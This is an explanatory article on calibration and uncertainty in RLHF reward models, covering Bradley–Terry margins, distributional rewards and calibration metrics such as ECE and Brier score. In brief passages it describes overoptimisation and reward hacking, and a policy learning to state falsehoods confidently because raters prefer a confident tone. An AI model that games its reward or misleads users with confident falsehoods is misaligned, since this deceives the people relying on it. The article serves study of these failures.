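# Calibration and uncertainty in reward models: single scores compared with reward distributions

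## What does a reward model predict, and what would it mean for it to be calibrated?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train language models. Developers build reward models because some of the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy for a person to recognise when comparing two answers.

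RLHF is now one of several techniques that developers apply after a language model has learned to predict text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. A program can check a sum or run code, but such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so helpfulness, safety and style still require a model of what people prefer.

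### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. After this fine-tuning, RLHF takes three steps.

The first is to collect comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Liu and colleagues give an example pair from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the user preferred that answer.

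Next, developers fit the reward model to these choices. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which produces the next word, and trained the network to output a single number.

In the third step the policy, meaning the language model in training, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the policy can drift towards strange text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. It maximises the average of

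r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ is the policy before this step. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the whole deduction goes by the name of KL penalty. The weight β sets its price. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β): it keeps the old policy's habits and tilts them towards high rewards. The penalty slows overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, but it does not repair the reward.

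### The prediction behind the score

Nobody ever gives the reward model a correct score to imitate. The training data hold only choices, so some assumption has to connect scores with choices, and the usual one is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The margin is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The logistic function σ converts the margin into the preference probability, which is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer.

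Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.10 and the Zuma answer 1.25 (both numbers are invented). The margin is 0.85. Since e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, the preference probability is 1/1.43, or about 70%. A margin of zero gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%.

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

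loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. In the example, the loss is 0.36 if the rater chooses Ramaphosa and 1.21 if the rater chooses Zuma. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

This loss depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. Let q be the share of raters who prefer y₁, and m the margin. The average loss on that pair is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m)). Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability, σ(m), equals q. In the ideal case, training therefore moves the margin to the value that matches the raters' split. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, a margin of 0.85 (a predicted probability of about 70%) gives an average loss of 0.611,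 while a margin of 2.2 (about 90%) gives 0.765.

In real training, when a pair carries only one label, the loss on it keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. A network large enough to memorise its training pairs can therefore learn margins that imply more agreement than a survey of raters would find. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted within a single pass. They had to keep the comparisons from each prompt together to avoid this.

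The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both in the example leaves the margin at 0.85 and the probability at 70%. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 2.10 therefore has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and the comparisons do not determine whether a poem scored 2.10 is better than a tax answer scored 1.25. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. Such a shift does not change the optimal policy either, because the constant cancels when the probabilities for a prompt are made to sum to one.

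Doubling both scores, however, changes the prediction about raters, because it raises the margin to 1.70 and the probability to 85%. So to judge whether a reward model's confidence is justified, we have to look at the margins between scores.

### Calibration

Weather forecasting is the standard example of calibration. Dawid wrote in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other probability. This definition requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not a "true" chance of rain for any particular day.

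For a reward model, the forecast is the preference probability and the event is a rater's choice. Take all the pairs to which the model assigns 70%. If it is calibrated, raters chose the first answer in 70% of them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, writes the condition as

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ | predicted probability = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

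If a reward model predicts a 70% chance that raters will prefer the first answer in each of a set of pairs, it is overconfident if they chose that answer in only 60% of the pairs and underconfident if they chose it in 80%.

Calibration in this sense is a fairly weak requirement because it concerns groups of predictions, and errors within a group can cancel. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give the example of two kinds of day that both have a 30% forecast of rain. If it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the average can be 30% even though neither forecast was right. Similarly, a reward model could assign 70% to a batch of coding pairs and a batch of poetry pairs and be calibrated overall, even though raters agreed with it 80% of the time on code and 60% on poems.

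A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative, as in Dawid's example of one who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Similarly, if a reward model gives every answer the same score, every margin is zero and every preference probability is 50%. The model is calibrated because the order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary, which makes 50% the correct overall frequency. But it can't help anyone choose between answers, so calibration is useful only together with some ability to tell them apart.

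Calibration also holds only relative to a population of prompts, answers and raters. A reward model that is calibrated on the choices of forty contractors may not be calibrated for the participants in PRISM, or on the answers that a policy writes after long training.

### Two reasons for a probability near 50%

Unlike a day's weather, which happens only once, a preference comparison has the advantage that it can be repeated. A laboratory can show the same pair of answers to a hundred people, and it will often find that they disagree.

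Lambert's textbook, The RLHF Book, compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other opens with sympathy and then suggests a single practice run. Neither reply is wrong, and raters might well split almost evenly between them. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "Two reasonable annotators may disagree". Asking more raters would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. Statisticians call this irreducible variation in the labels aleatoric uncertainty.

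People comparing the same texts often disagree about which is better. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported that they agreed with one another in only about 60% of comparisons among four texts.

Disagreement between raters limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If a share q of raters favours the first answer, two raters picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². At 72.6% agreement, q is about 84%. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers could then correctly predict a single rater's choice at most about 84% of the time on average. This calculation treats each rater as a random draw from one pool, and it includes disagreement caused by carelessness as well as by real differences of taste.

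Suppose instead that two Swahili answers to a question about a child's dose of paracetamol are identical except that one gives ten times the safe amount. Competent raters would nearly all choose the safe answer. A reward model trained on comparisons that were over 96% English, as InstructGPT's dataset was, may still give the two answers nearly equal scores, or score the unsafe one much higher. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from the model's lack of relevant data, and a few thousand Swahili comparisons might well remove it.

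A single preference probability cannot separate the two cases, because 50% is a possible output for both. To tell them apart one has to consider the whole range of reward models that fit the training data about equally well. Write Y for the rater's choice (1 or 0) and θ for the parameters of one such model. The standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences, is

total variance of Y = variance across θ of the predicted probability + average over θ of the label variance.

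The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If every plausible model predicts 50% for the presentation pair, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. If half the plausible models predict 98% for the Swahili pair and half predict 2%, the first term is 0.23 and the second is 0.02. The total is 0.25 for both pairs, but only the Swahili pair is a good use of an annotation budget.

### Scores and distributions of scores

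Most reward models in use are point-estimate reward models, which give each answer a single number with no measure of uncertainty. A small margin between two answers' scores can still represent aleatoric uncertainty about which one a rater will prefer. The Bradley–Terry model treats the rewards as fixed and the rater's choice as the only source of randomness.

A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each answer. In a common version, the network returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The preference probability is the average of σ(R₁ − R₂) over draws of the two rewards, and more spread moves it towards 50%. If the mean rewards of two answers again differ by 0.85 and the draws are independent, the preference probability is 70% with no spread, about 65% with a standard deviation of 1 on each answer, and about 57% with a standard deviation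 of 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of this scheme.

For a single pair, a smaller margin can express the same uncertainty as the spread, since a point-estimate model reaches 65% with a margin of about 0.62. But the spread belongs to the individual answer, so two answers can have the same mean reward and very different spreads, and a developer can treat them differently when choosing which one to reinforce. In a "distributional" model, the spread can represent either disagreement among raters or the model's lack of data, depending on how the developer trains it.

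### Calibration of the policy's own confidence

As Thies and colleagues point out, research on RLHF also uses "calibration" to mean whether a language model's confidence in its own answers is justified. If a model answers a thousand factual questions and states 85% confidence each time, it is calibrated when about 850 answers are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies this kind of calibration. In one of its experiments, a language model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution, predicts the next draw and states its confidence. The prediction is checked against the actual next draw, so the result doesn't depend on a rater's preferences.

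A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters prefer each answer, even when the answers they prefer are false. Raters sometimes reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 80% of them prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. A reward model that gives the false answer an 80% chance of being preferred is then perfectly calibrated, but a policy trained on its scores learns to state false things confidently.

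## What is lost when a reward model is judged only by how well it ranks answers?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that were not in its training data. The model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the answer the rater chose. This measure depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so a correct ranking by a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one by a margin of 10.

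Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards leaves ranking accuracy unchanged, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. The Ramaphosa and Zuma answers again show this. Their invented scores of 2.10 and 1.25 give a margin of 0.85 and a preference probability of 70%. Cubing both scores keeps the answers in the same order but raises the margin to 7.31 and the probability to 99.9%. Taking the logarithms of the original scores also keeps the order, but lowers the margin to 0.52 and the probability to 63%.

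Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that ranking answers correctly is enough for many purposes. If a learned reward is an increasing function of the true reward, it will pick the same best answer from any set, even if the probabilities it implies are wrong. That is enough for a developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is not enough for training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy weights each answer by exp(r/β) and so depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

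A reward model can rank answers perfectly without learning anything about how many raters agree. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a class of training losses recovers the right order in the limit. The defining property of this class is confusingly called classification calibration, and it requires only that the best margin have the right sign. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin in favour of the chosen answer, is in this class. Its best margin is 1 whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the first answer.

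### The cost of a tripled margin

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and one reward model gives A the correct margin of 0.85 over B. A second model gives every answer three times the reward, so its margin is 2.55 and it predicts that 93% of raters prefer A. Both models rank A above B, so both rankings match the preferences of 70% of the raters.

Telling them apart requires a score that uses the predicted probability. One is the log loss, which is also the training loss. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

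| Margin | Predicted probability of A | Ranking accuracy | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% (a coin toss) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 2.55 | 93% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.26 |

By either score, the model with tripled rewards does worse than a model that gives every pair 50%, even though it ranks far better. This is because of the 30% of raters who choose B. Tripling the rewards raises the log loss for each of them from 1.21 to 2.63, but lowers it by only 0.28 for each rater who chooses A.

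Published results also show that methods with similar accuracy can differ in log loss, and that a more accurate method can have a higher log loss. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. On its hard chat questions, two methods had accuracies of 49.56% and 49.67% but log losses of 1.055 and 1.431. On the safety questions, the most accurate method (83.28%) had a higher log loss than an ensemble that ranked 78.55% of the pairs correctly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* accordingly reports a calibration error alongside accuracy.

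Good probabilities imply a good ranking. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression, which is what Bradley–Terry training amounts to when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Their notion of calibration is stricter than the usual one because it requires the predicted probability to match the true one for each input, not just on average over a group. If the root mean square gap between the two is five percentage points, the error rate is at most ten points above the lowest possible. A low error rate doesn't guarantee good probabilities, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not the error rate.

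### Why training inflates margins

A reward model can learn inflated margins even though its training loss is a proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) distinguishes what a loss favours in expectation from what training on it produces, and large networks often end up overconfident despite a proper loss.

Suppose ten pairs each set a gentle reply against a blunt one, and a single rater labels each pair. Seven raters choose the gentle reply and three choose the blunt one. A small model that cannot tell the ten pairs apart has to give them all the same margin. That margin settles at a predicted probability of 70% for the gentle reply, because the three dissenting labels keep it from growing further.

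A large model can recognise each pair by its wording and fit a separate margin to it. Each pair has only one label, so no conflicting label limits that margin. If m is the margin in favour of the chosen answer, the slope of the loss for a single pair is σ(m) − 1. The slope is −0.30 at a margin of 0.85 and −0.07 at 2.55, and it never reaches zero at a finite margin, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If each training step moves the margin in proportion to the slope, reaching a predicted probability of 99% for the chosen answer takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as many again.

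Preference datasets are often close to this extreme. In a typical dataset for reward modelling, each answer appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. The Arena data they describe cover 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. Adding a few raters per comparison still gives only a rough estimate of how strong a preference is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. With three raters, all three will choose the favoured answer 51% of the time.

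A single label can also spoil the ranking. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third once. The first answer has a 73% chance of winning that one comparison. Whichever answer wins, the fully trained model scores it infinitely higher than the loser, so there is a 27% chance that the third answer ends up ranked above the first.

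Wu and colleagues analyzed a linear model with more parameters than training examples, which can fit every label, including the noisy ones. As gradient descent continues, the direction of the weight vector settles while its length grows without limit. Late in training, further steps therefore have roughly the same effect as the tripling above, raising confidence without changing the order of the answers. Wu and colleagues prove that the log loss on new data goes to infinity and that the calibration error stays above a fixed positive level.

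Their setting is idealised, since the features are fixed and the labels follow a logistic model exactly. A real reward model changes its features as it learns. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in such models in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The last layer computes the reward from a vector of internal features, and Bradley–Terry training makes the lengths of these vectors vary too much. The paper identifies this as the main reason reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers.

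Hard labels also hide the strength of a preference. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) observes that a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. How much this matters depends on how the label is chosen. If it is the vote of one randomly chosen rater, then among a hundred 51% pairs about 49 labels will favour the less preferred answer, and a model that generalises across those pairs can recover the split. If the developer records only the majority's choice, all hundred labels will favour the preferred answer, and no amount of such data would bring the model's reward margin down to the correct 0.04.

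### What restrains the growth

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, even when the model has enough parameters to fit every label. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so developers have to look for a good stopping point using comparisons held out of training.

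Another option is a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, which makes the best margin finite. Wu and colleagues show that early stopping and the matching L2 penalty give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415. This is a loose connection for calibration, because a factor of three separates 70% from 93% in the example above.

Other penalties act directly on the rewards or the probabilities. Hong and colleagues penalise each training batch whose rewards do not sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. They designed this to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, so any gain in calibration would be a by-product. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term whose slope grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the distance between the predicted probability and 1. The slope of the ordinary Bradley–Terry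 loss shrinks in proportion to ε, so the two balance at a finite margin.

When every observed preference is 0 or 1, the best-fitting rewards are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF avoids them in practice largely because restraints such as early stopping and weight penalties keep its reward models underfit. But these restraints limit all reward margins without regard to how far raters agree, so they can shrink a correct 99% preference along with an inflated 70% one.

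Soft labels record how strongly one answer is preferred over the other. If the training target for a pair is 0.7 instead of 1, the margin between the two scores stops growing at 0.85. With a target of 0.51 it stops at 0.04, and with 0.99 it stops at 4.6. The target can come from the share of raters who chose each answer, or from an AI judge that states its confidence, as Hahami and colleagues suggest.

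After each pass through the data, Zhu and colleagues move every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction. On pairs with many comparisons, the model learns the true split before the labels have moved far. On a pair with only one comparison, the label drifts towards the model's initial prediction of even odds, and the single vote loses most of its effect. This protects against errors such as the infinite margin in the three-answer example, but it cannot show what a larger group of raters would have chosen.

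Hahami and colleagues also recommend the Brier score as a training loss because, they argue, it preserves the annotators' confidence. It can do so only if the labels record that confidence. With a hard label, which records only the preferred answer, the Brier score is lowest at a predicted probability of 1, just like the log loss. Its slope shrinks much faster as the prediction approaches 1, and at 99% it is about fifty times smaller than the slope of the log loss, so training inflates the prediction more slowly.

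After training, a developer can still shrink the margins by temperature scaling, which divides every reward by one constant chosen to minimise the log loss on fresh comparisons. Dividing by 3 would fully correct the tripled model and, as Roitman notes, leave the ranking unchanged. But a model whose margins are three times too large for poems and right for code would need a separate constant for each subject, and enough labelled comparisons to fit them all.

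### Three meanings of a predicted 50%

No correction to the margin can separate pairs that have the same margin. For example, suppose a reward model gives a margin of zero to three pairs. The first is two equally good summaries of a train timetable that differ only in word order, so raters pick between them at random. The second is a blunt and a sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation, where raters have firm preferences but split evenly. The third is two Swahili answers about a child's dose of paracetamol, where raters would agree but the model has almost no relevant data.

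A developer would want to respond differently to each pair. Either timetable summary will do. For the presentation, it might be worth training the policy to find out what kind of help the user wants. For the Swahili pair, the developer would want to collect more labels and distrust the score until they arrive. The margin is zero in all three cases, and dividing it by a constant doesn't change that, so the developer would need other information to tell the cases apart.

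More votes of the same kind would reveal the Swahili error, but they would not distinguish the timetable case from the presentation case. If the laboratory asked the same people again a week later, many would choose a different timetable summary, but few would change their choice of reply in the presentation case. A dataset with one anonymous choice per person does not record how often people change their choices.

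*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences behind them. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations. A developer looking for an answer that nobody ranks last should pick everyone's second choice, which is B in the first population and A in the second, but the pairwise percentages are identical and cannot show which population the developer has.

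Probabilities other than 50% are ambiguous too. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each rater perceives an answer's true quality plus a personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases on two answers has the same spread for every prompt and pair. If the spread varies, the preference probability becomes σ(d/s), where d is the difference in quality and s measures the spread. A difference of 0.85 with s = 1 gives 70%, and so does a difference of 2.55 with s = 3. The margin the model learns is d/s, so a modest margin can reflect a small difference in quality that raters judge consistently or a large one on which their tastes vary widely.

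### What a single score can still express

A scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry likelihood expresses aleatoric uncertainty through its preference probability, and that probability can be correct. Some papers on reward uncertainty therefore overstate the case against single scores. Hahami and colleagues write that these models provide no uncertainty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly find no mechanism in the standard model to capture it.

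Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a reward model's predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of an answer's features and the network is fitted well. The margins are harder to estimate where raters nearly agree, because a small error in the probability p is multiplied by about 1/(p(1 − p)) in the margin. That factor is about 5 at 70% and 100 at 99%. The theorem is compatible with the infinite margins described earlier, which arise when comparisons are few relative to what the model can memorise.

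A point-estimate model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Suppose it has learned a margin of 0.85 from ten similar comparisons, seven of which favoured the first answer. The 70% preference rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons had favoured that answer, the standard error would be half a point, but the margin would still be 0.85. On a pair unlike anything in the training data, the loss does not directly constrain the margin, which could as easily be 3 as zero.

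Duan and colleagues describe the standard reward model as a special case of a Bayesian one. The standard model maps each answer to fixed features and applies fixed final-layer weights, while the Bayesian model has a probability distribution over each. In their scheme, the distribution over features represents the ambiguity of people's preferences, and the distribution over weights represents what the model has not learned.

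The standard model also gives each answer a single score, with no spread to show how uncertain that score is. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out that a policy trained on single scores has to treat them all as equally reliable, whether an answer resembles thousands in the training data or is a strange mix of languages and headings.

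## How is the calibration of a reward model measured?

The definition of calibration concerns all pairs with exactly the same predicted probability, but a test set may contain only one pair at 0.713. Evaluators therefore pool similar predictions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and what raters actually did, and averages the gaps:

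ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total, so fuller bins count for more.

### ECE on ten pairs

In the ten invented pairs below, the favourite is the answer to which the reward model gives the higher reward.

| Pair | Predicted probability of the favourite | Did the rater choose the favourite? | Predicted probability of the chosen answer |
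|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | no | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | no | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.85 | yes | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.70 | yes | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.70 | no | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.65 | yes | 0.65 |

With bins 0.2 wide, pairs 1 to 5 fall between 0.8 and 1. Their average prediction is 0.90, but raters chose the favourite in three of the five, a frequency of 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. Pairs 6 to 10 fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average prediction of 0.70 and an observed frequency of 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. Each bin holds half the pairs, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20.

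A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model is underconfident at (0.70, 0.80), just above the diagonal, and overconfident at (0.90, 0.60), well below it.

Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first. If an evaluator feeds in the pairs as stored, the values being binned are the probabilities the model gave to the chosen answers, shown in the last column of the table. The rater chose that answer in every pair, so the observed frequency in every bin is 100% and the ECE is one minus the column's average, or 0.40. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks miscalibrated when measured this way. If it gives 70% to the answer it favours in each of 100 pairs and is right in 70 of them, the column holds seventy entries of 0.7 and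 thirty of 0.3, and the apparent ECE is 0.42.

*RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every pair in both orders, with the label reversed the second time. Pair 3 then contributes a prediction of 0.90 that did not come true and a prediction of 0.10 that did. The diagram gains two mirror-image points at (0.30, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.40), and the ECE is again 0.20. Because of this symmetry, an overconfident reward model produces a curve that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident one produces an S-shape.

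Some evaluations present each pair in only one order. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so the label is always 1 and the reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Calibration errors from this setup are hard to compare with those in *RewardUQ*.

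### What the bins hide and what they add

Binning can hide calibration error because positive and negative gaps between prediction and true frequency cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the pairs in the top bin have a prediction of 0.85 and a true frequency of 0.95, and the other half have a prediction of 0.95 and a true frequency of 0.85. Both averages are 0.90, so the bin shows no gap, although every prediction is off by 0.10. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it.

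With limited data, chance has the opposite effect and inflates ECE. If a true probability is 70% and the bin holds five pairs, the observed frequency misses 70% by 17 points on average. A perfectly calibrated model with the predictions in the table would have an ECE of about 0.15 from chance alone, so the measured 0.20 is little evidence of miscalibration. With 500 pairs in each bin, chance would contribute only about 0.014. This is why *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns against comparing ECE values from test sets of different sizes.

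Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each bin contains fewer pairs. With n test cases and N bins, the strength of the evidence for a small calibration error ε is roughly nε²/√(2N), according to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*. Using four times as many bins therefore requires twice as many test cases to get equally strong evidence of the same error.

The choice of bins can affect the ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured how well the language model GPT-5.2 judged its own answers to exam questions, and the ECE differed by up to 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model stated mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin. Reward margins vary continuously, so they should be less sensitive to bin edges. But *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that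 changing the number of bins can reverse which of two models has the lower error, so a small difference in ECE between two reward models means little unless it holds for several choices of bins.

### Why ECE needs a proper scoring rule beside it

A model can reach an ECE of zero without learning to tell good answers from bad ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned measures give good scores to a predictor that always returns the dataset's average. The model from the first section that gives every answer the same score is such a predictor.

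A model can also have an ECE of zero if it ranks 75% of pairs correctly and always gives the response it prefers a probability of 75%. Because the probability is the same for every pair, it doesn't help identify which quarter of the rankings are wrong.

The Brier score and the log loss, the two proper scoring rules from the previous section, do not have this weakness. If q is the observed frequency among pairs with prediction p, the Brier score splits into two parts:

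average Brier score = average of (p − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The first part is calibration error. The second shrinks as the model gets better at separating pairs with predictable outcomes from pairs with unpredictable ones. For a model that always predicts 50%, the parts are 0 and 0.25. For the ten pairs in the table, with each prediction replaced by its bin's average, they are 0.05 and 0.20. Both models score 0.25 in total, but using the correct probabilities for the second model's two bins would lower its score to 0.20.

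The ten-pair model has a log loss of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always guessing 50%. Pairs 3 and 4 account for about 60% of its total loss, because the model gave the rater's chosen answer only a 10% chance in each. A single prediction of 0% for a chosen answer would make the average infinite. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines the verdicts of many reward models and AI judges, therefore keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the loss on any pair to about 6.9.

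That paper uses log loss and the Brier score as its main measures because they need no bins. They also don't require counting each pair in both orders, since an error of 0.3 about one answer is also an error of 0.3 about the other. The paper calls them direct measures of calibration quality, which is a slight overstatement because a model can lower its Brier score through the second part of the score alone, with its calibration error unchanged. Park and colleagues note that perfect calibration doesn't bring the Brier score to zero, so a score of 0.18 is hard to interpret without a comparison. ECE and a proper score together are more informative than either alone.

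### Being right and matching the raters

All these measures compare a prediction with a label, and the label can represent different things. Suppose a reward model gives one response a 90% probability of being preferred in each of a hundred pairs. In one test set, nine out of ten raters agree with the model's choice on every pair. In another, raters are unanimous on every pair but agree with the model on only ninety. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, the label matches the model's choice about ninety times in both sets, so the ECE is close to zero in both. But the 90% describes how raters split in the first set and how often the model is right in the second.

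If the label is instead the majority's choice, the observed frequency in the second set doesn't change. In the first set, the majority always chooses the favourite, so the observed frequency is 100% and the model gets an ECE of 0.10, even though its prediction exactly matches the split among the raters.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), using ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an oracle that outputs the true vote shares. It always agrees with the majority, but its average confidence is only about 75%, so its ECE is 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, even though the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares was 0.26. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to 0.03 but reduced that distance only to 0.22.

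Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes replacing the observed frequency in each bin with the average of the labels' probabilities, such as vote shares. In a simulation, a model that outputs the true probabilities scores exactly zero on this measure. The same model's ordinary ECE, calculated with labels rounded to 0 or 1, is 0.115 whether the test has 500 cases or 10,000.

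ECE favours overconfidence when labels are rounded or set by majority vote, but not when each label is a random draw, such as a single vote from a random rater. Leznik argues that it also does so for random draws, because a correct prediction of 0.51 is always about 0.5 away from its outcome. That is true of a single case, but ECE compares averages over a bin. Among a thousand such cases about 510 come true, so the gap is near zero, while a model that predicted 0.99 for them would have a gap of 0.48. Leznik accepts in the introduction that ECE tends to zero here as data grow.

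The choice of label also affects attempts to correct a model's calibration. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted the scaling constant once to majority labels and once to vote shares. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on one part of ChaosNLI, the majority fit had the better ECE against majority labels (0.091 compared with 0.130) but the worse Brier score against vote shares (0.184 compared with 0.140), so an evaluator's preferred fit would depend on the target. In the other five language experiments, the fit to vote shares did better on both measures. That fit also had an advantage, because Dogah tuned it on half of the ChaosNLI test questions and scored it on the rest.

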